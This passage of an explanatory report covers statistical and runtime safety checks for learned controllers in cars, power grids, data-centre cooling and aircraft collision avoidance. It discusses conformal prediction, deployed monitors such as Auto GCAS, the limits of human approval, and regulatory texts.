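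Adding a sensor that reports "wet" on 80% of wet roads and 10% of dry ones gives δ = 0.7, so the two error rates must add up to at least 0.3. A check that follows the sensor reaches this limit, with ᾱ = 0.2 and β = 0.1. From there, the designer can lower one error rate by raising the other, but lowering both requires better information.

The limit applies only if the check relies on telling the two states apart while the car is running. Engineers can avoid it by showing in advance that one of the states never occurs, for example because the vehicle works only in a dry warehouse. The check can also accept only actions that are safe in both states. For this car, that means braking at about 3.2 m/s² or more, which is unnecessarily cautious on a dry road. If no proposal is safe in both states, the fallback has to take over.

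### Conformal prediction

The grid example assumed that the load was within 5 MW of the reading with 99% probability. Conformal prediction derives such ranges from data without assuming a particular distribution of errors.

Suppose engineers record 99 braking runs and measure how far the car overshoots its predicted stopping distance in each. The 90th smallest of these errors is 3 m. If the next run is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that the order of the runs carries no information, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The error is therefore at most 3 m with a probability of at least 90%, and the check can add 3 m to every predicted stopping distance. In general, for n calibration runs and a tolerated error rate α, the margin is the error with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

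The 90% coverage is an average over calibration sets and future runs, so it need not hold in every situation. If one run in ten is on a wet road, a margin that is always large enough on dry roads and never large enough on wet ones still has 90% coverage.

Coverage, meaning how often a prediction set contains the actual outcome, also differs from safety. In *Decision-calibrated prediction sets for robust power system operations*, Stratigakos, Wen and colleagues (2026) scheduled generation and reserves 15 minutes ahead on a 5-bus grid with two wind farms. For each period, a learned model produced a set of plausible wind outputs, and the schedule had to respect the limits for every output in the set. They chose the size of the sets using about 1,500 past cases and tested the schedules on about 4,400 later ones. They compared calibrating the sets to contain the actual wind output at the target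 rate with calibrating them on whether the schedule met its reserve and line limits. The table is for one of the set shapes they tested.

| Target | Wind inside the set, calibrated on wind | Limits met, calibrated on wind | Limits met, calibrated on limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 82.1% | 89.1% | 84.1% |
| 90% | 91.6% | 95.0% | 92.9% |
| 95% | 95.6% | 97.6% | 95.5% |

A schedule can meet its limits even when the wind falls outside the set, so calibrating on wind was more cautious than necessary. Calibrating on wind raised the average cost by about 0.7% on this grid and 5% on a larger one with 73 buses. On the larger grid, the same set shape calibrated on limits missed the 90% and 95% targets by less than one percentage point. The theory allows for such misses because it guarantees the target only on average and for exchangeable data, and the test cases came later in the year than the calibration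 cases. Stratigakos and colleagues recommend recalibrating periodically.

### When a new controller changes the data

A new controller can invalidate a conformal margin by taking the system to different states. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, construct an extreme example in which the model reverses the direction of the control. The original controller moves the system away from danger in every run, but the model predicts the opposite. A margin calibrated to the model's error under this controller is built into a barrier filter. The filter then overrides the safe action, and with some settings every run becomes unsafe. The margin was valid for the original controller, but the filter's actions make the model's error larger than the margin.

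They also tested less extreme errors in a simulated maze with 17 obstacles. In each of 20 rounds, they collected 200 calibration runs and 500 test runs. The margin was meant to cover the model's error in 90% of runs.

| Calibration method | Error within the margin | Runs without a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| Once, at the start | 66.8% | 100% |
| Every round | 87.2% | 100% |
| Every round, with an allowance for the next change | 99.8% | 100% |

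Recalibrating every round fell short because each new margin changed the controller, which changed the errors. The third method adds an allowance for the largest increase in error that the next change of controller could cause. Calculating this allowance requires known limits on how strongly the system and the controller react to changes, and the theoretical allowance can grow exponentially with the length of a run. No method led to a violation, presumably because the filter guards against errors in the worst direction and few errors were in that direction.

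People may also react to the controller. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, simulated a pedestrian who moves away from an approaching car. The car's prediction did not account for this reaction. A margin calibrated only once covered the pedestrian's path in almost none of the later runs, although the target was 90%. The method with an allowance met the target with a margin of about 0.78 instead of 0.54.

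Wan and colleagues therefore warn that conformal ranges calibrated with one controller do not automatically hold for others. A margin for a load meter's error can still hold after the surrogate is replaced if the meter's noise does not depend on the dispatch. But changing a car's driving model probably invalidates a margin for how pedestrians behave around the car, since they may react differently to the new model.

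Another approach adjusts the margin while the system runs. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, use a filter that widens the margin after its safety estimate proves too optimistic and narrows it after the estimate proves adequate. This keeps the long-run average rate of overoptimistic estimates near a chosen target without requiring exchangeable data. They tested it on a simulated car that had to reach goals among obstacles using only camera images, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps for each design.

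| Filter | Unsafe steps per 1,000 | Goals reached per run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 287.2 | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive, 10% target | 19.9 | 0.80 |

The adaptive filter reduced unsafe steps by 86% compared with the fixed one, but the car reached about 30% fewer goals. A step counted as unsafe if the learned safety function gave it a negative value, so the 86% figure depends on that function's accuracy and does not measure collisions. Huriot and colleagues call the guarantee soft. It limits the average number of errors but not when they happen, and the filter adapts only after an error occurs.

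### Small rates over many decisions

A grid operator who dispatches every five minutes makes 105,120 decisions a year. If 0.1% of them fail, that is about 105 failures. A car that decides every half second makes 7,200 decisions an hour, and about seven of them would fail at the same rate.

These averages hold whether or not the failures are independent, but the timing can differ greatly. A broken meter could cause all 105 failures in a row, in less than nine hours. Operators might cope with two isolated overloads a week but not with nearly nine hours of continuous overload.

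If the operator bounds the yearly risk by adding up the risks of single decisions, keeping the probability of any failure in a year below 1% requires a failure rate of about one in ten million per decision. Conformal prediction cannot readily provide this, because the lowest error rate it can guarantee with n calibration cases is 1/(n + 1). At one case every five minutes, collecting the ten million cases needed would take about a century.

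Testing the complete system has a similar limit. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) uses N fresh test runs, of which k failed, to derive a distribution for the probability that a run is safe. By this formula, an operator who sees no failures in 1,000 runs can be 95% confident that at least 99.7% of runs are safe. Showing with the same confidence that at most one run in ten million fails would take about 30 million runs without a failure. The result would also apply only to the controller tested, so the operator would have to repeat the tests after retraining.

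The bound from Wan and colleagues does not require adding up a separate risk for every decision if a single probability Γ covers the whole year, where Γ is the probability that the true state falls outside its range at any time in that year. Statistical methods can produce such ranges, though they are wider than ranges for a single moment. If engineers can instead establish a firm physical limit on the sensor error, the range always contains the true state and Γ is zero, however many decisions the operator makes.

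## How are these checks used in real systems, and what do regulators ask for?

Two systems with well-documented checks have been running for years. One uses a learned model to control cooling in Google's data centres. The other supervises a human pilot to keep fighter aircraft from flying into the ground.

### Google's data-centre cooling

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended data centre cooling settings, which operators reviewed and entered themselves. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how, by 2018, the system was controlling the cooling in several data centres directly. Every five minutes, neural networks take readings from thousands of sensors and predict how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature. The system discards actions it has little confidence in,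 then picks the one that should use the least energy while staying within limits written by the operators. The data centre's control system checks the instructions against its own limits before carrying them out.

Both comparisons are constraint checks. The second can catch instructions that a fault in the cloud software or the connection has corrupted, but not an error that appears in both lists of limits. Google also monitors the plant continuously and returns control to conventional rules if the learned controller breaks a limit. A verified monitor would have to switch to the fallback earlier, while the fallback could still prevent the violation. Reacting afterwards is probably good enough for cooling, where a slightly high temperature does little harm if corrected soon.

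Google kept the system within a narrower range than the equipment allows, giving up some possible savings. Energy use per unit of cooling still fell by 12% at launch and by about 30% after nine months. These are Google's own figures and are based on a comparison with past performance, so other changes at the data centres may have contributed.

The later evidence comes from a better test and shows smaller savings. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane report savings of about 9% and 13% in live experiments at two sites. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), one was a university campus and the other a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Both experiments used A/B tests to compare the learned controller with the existing one. The controller had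 learned from past data because trying actions in an occupied building is expensive and unsafe. The survey describes the work as field experiments, not a lasting rollout.

The survey also casts doubt on whether Google's data centres use reinforcement learning, since the published description would fit a controller that only predicts and optimises. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024), however, describes the controller as reinforcement learning. The local check works the same way in either case, because it tests only the instructions.

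### Models that only advise

On power grids, most of the uses that utilities describe are advisory, meaning that the model informs people's decisions and does not operate the grid. For example, Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reported in September 2026 that utilities in New York use AI to predict outages and electricity use, and to find trees near power lines in drone images. One of them, National Grid, has deployed a system called GridCARE that helps free up capacity so that large customers can connect. The US Department of Energy is now funding tools to help manage grid operations and support operators in real time (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*).

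Similarly, in air traffic control, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced an airspace management system in September 2026. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the FAA's first use of AI to manage airspace. Human controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

### A monitor that takes over from the pilot

Fighter pilots sometimes crash an undamaged aircraft because they lose consciousness in a tight turn, become disoriented or concentrate too hard on a target. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to US Air Force statistics in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. Lockheed Martin, the Air Force and NASA developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control when such a crash is imminent. The same design would work if a learned controller replaced the pilot.

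*Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (Skoog, 2009) describes software that continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery immediately. The recovery consists of a short delay, a roll to wings level, a 5 g pull-up and a climb. The software compares the predicted path with a digital terrain map, allowing for errors in both. When the recovery can't be delayed any longer, an autopilot flies it and then returns control to the pilot, who can also override the system. In the terms used for verified monitors, the pull-up is the fallback and the system acts near the edge of the recoverable set.

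The designers ranked three requirements: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because pilots can switch the system off, as Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) point out in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, and many would do so if it interrupted their missions.

Earlier systems judged danger by height above the ground, which is a poor measure of urgency. At 300 m over flat ground, an aircraft descending at 15 m/s has 20 seconds before impact, while one descending at 150 m/s has two. The Auto GCAS team therefore used time instead. Test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting, then rated their anxiety to show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than intended. The automatic recovery has to start within the nuisance budget, which is the interval between the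 point where a recovery stops being a nuisance and the last moment when a maximum-effort recovery would still clear the ground.

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, who trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. A crew member quoted in Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* said that on the last test flight, the aircraft flew low enough to kick up dirt from the desert floor without triggering a recovery.

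Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* reports that the tests included 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. These were planned manoeuvres, and the first ones left the pilot at least four seconds to step in if the system did nothing. If they had instead been a random sample of real emergencies, engineers could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.2% of recoveries fail. Lyons and colleagues say the designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of crash that had happened in the past.

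Lockheed Martin says Auto GCAS has saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since entering service in late 2014. The head of the company's Israeli division gave the same numbers as a minimum when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the US Navy will also install it on Super Hornet and Growler aircraft. Lockheed Martin does not say how often the system has interrupted pilots needlessly or failed to prevent a crash, so its error rate in service is unclear.

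This evidence comes from tests and use rather than mathematical proof. Work at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory has brought proofs closer to practice. *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues, 2021) describes a verified watchdog meant to keep experimental autonomous aircraft inside their test range. It also warns that a main controller and its fallback can interfere with each other, so that the aircraft makes little progress towards its goal.

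### The same idea in a light aircraft

A monitor that suits a fighter may not suit a small private aircraft. In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) tested a version that NASA designed for light aircraft. In more than 60,000 simulated situations with a Cessna 172, a common four-seater, its protection rate was 98.45%. The researchers then ran the software on position data from more than 8,000 real flights, most of them in the busy airspace around Los Angeles. On 34% of these flights, it would have taken over unnecessarily at least once.

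Most of these activations happened near airports, because an aircraft about to land is also descending towards the ground. The software already switches itself off in zones around runways. In one month of data, this reduced the share of flights with an activation from 60% to 34%. Larger zones would presumably reduce it further, but the system cannot prevent a crash inside them.

The true nuisance rate may differ somewhat, because the recordings contained only about one position per second and the researchers had to estimate the aircraft's roll angle from them. At least one false activation came from an error in the recorded altitude.

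The simulations also showed how an inaccurate model weakens a monitor. The software's predicted path drifted from the simulated aircraft's path in left turns. Recoveries succeeded in 96.6% of cases with a climbing left turn and 98.8% with a climbing right turn. Many of the failures happened at very low speed in steep mountains, where few manoeuvres would have worked.

### Human approval as a check

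Many operators rely on a person to approve what a model proposes. This can work if the person has enough time, but control systems often allow very little. In the braking example, the car is travelling at 20 m/s with 12 m of spare distance, so if it holds its speed while someone considers the request, it uses up that distance in 0.6 seconds.

Shapiro describes a student pilot who passed out in a turn of more than 8 g. His instructor, flying another aircraft, saw the danger and repeatedly called on him to recover, but could not help. The student was less than four seconds from impact when Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft up. An Air Force review of accidents had found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because the pilot reacted too slowly or was incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical failure.

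Warnings do not solve this problem, because someone still has to respond to them. Hook and colleagues cite earlier findings that pilots soon began to ignore ground warnings, or switched them off, because so many were false. Airliners have a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. A study for the SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European air traffic research partnership, notes that pilots often do not follow these instructions exactly, which makes the system less effective. Airbus has therefore certified an autopilot that follows the instructions on some of its aircraft.

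Workload matters even when there is enough time to review each recommendation. A system that makes a recommendation every five minutes makes 288 a day. If an operator needs two minutes to review each one, the reviews take almost ten hours. Google's operators complained that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, so the company automated the process. The operators now set the limits and can switch the learned controller off, but they do not approve each action. This seems a better use of their time if the automatic checks are sound.

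People also come to rely on a model that is usually right. If one dispatch in 1,000 is infeasible and the operator approves a dispatch every five minutes, an infeasible one comes up about every three and a half days. After hundreds of good proposals in a row, few people would examine the next one closely. Even a careful operator would need the calculated line flows to spot an overload like the one from (123, 27), and a constraint check that uses those flows would already have found it.

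Lyons and colleagues raise a related concern about Auto GCAS, whose display shows pilots how close they are to an automatic recovery. The test pilots liked this display, but pilots who trust the system too much might use it to fly more aggressively. The system's designers assumed that pilots would not change how they fly.

Human approval is more useful for problems that the automatic check does not cover. An operator may know that a repair crew is working near a line, or that a meter has been giving strange readings all week. This knowledge helps most with decisions made hours ahead, such as the next day's schedule.

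### Standards, guidance and law

Official texts differ in which safeguards they specify and whether they are binding. Grosvenor and colleagues summarise the positions of aviation and nuclear regulators as of November 2026. The table combines these with rules for industrial control systems and power grids.

| Text | Binding? | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| ASTM F3269, on runtime assurance in aircraft | No, it is a voluntary standard | Independent monitor and assured fallback |
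| Papers on learned components from the FAA and its European counterpart, EASA | No | Testing, independent monitor, human supervision |
| SAE/EUROCAE process standard for AI in aircraft | No, still in development | Documented development process with independent verification |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's gap assessment (2024) | No | Physics-based models in safety roles |
| Guidance on AI in operational technology from CISA and partner agencies | No | Human oversight and fail-safes |
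| North American grid reliability standards | Yes | Staying within operating limits |
| New York regulator's order (September 2026) | Yes | Disclosure of AI uses and protocols |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 for critical infrastructure | Testing and human oversight |

Grosvenor and colleagues argue that aviation, space and nuclear authorities have converged on one pattern, in which a validated reference makes the decision, an independent check screens every consequential action, and a person can override the system. Their company, MSBAI, builds a product on this pattern, so it has an interest in that conclusion. They write that official guidance "now requires this pattern", but acknowledge that their sources include concept papers, a proposed rule and an unfinished standard. An aircraft maker still needs a regulator's approval, and these documents indicate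 what evidence the regulator may want.

Of these texts, ASTM F3269 describes the approach most similar to the monitors in earlier sections. Hook and colleagues use its architecture, which resembles Simplex, to explain their collision avoidance system. The standard does not depend on a person approving each action. The EASA and FAA papers focus more on how engineers develop and test the learned component itself.

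In nuclear power, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assessment lists several problems with learned models. The models may face conditions that differ from their training data, their reasoning is hard to inspect, and engineers often have no independent way to know the right answer in a test. In a proposed rule for microreactors, the commission also anticipates autonomous operation. The rule would be binding if adopted.

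CISA and its partners advise against using language models for safety decisions in industrial control systems. Their guidance allows other learned models if operators keep people responsible for safety and plan for model failures.

Grid rules in North America mostly concern how the grid performs. The mandatory reliability standards require operators to keep it within its limits, whichever tool proposed the dispatch. An operator who uses a surrogate therefore has a strong reason to check its output, even without a rule about AI. Utility Dive reports that a 17 September order from New York's utility regulator gave electricity, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their procedures for it. The regulator will then judge whether those procedures are adequate, so stricter requirements could follow.

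The EU AI Act is the broadest binding text in the table. It classifies an AI system as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. Providers must manage risks, test accuracy and robustness, and design the system so that people can oversee and stop it. The act also requires that overseers know they may rely too much on the system's output. It does not require a person to approve every action, and it mentions backup or fail-safe plans only as one way to make a system robust.

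These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them, The National Law Review reported that month. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

The high-risk rules may not cover a surrogate that only looks for cheap dispatches. The act's introductory text describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. A learned safety filter fits this description better than the surrogate it corrects, so the law may regulate the filter more strictly.
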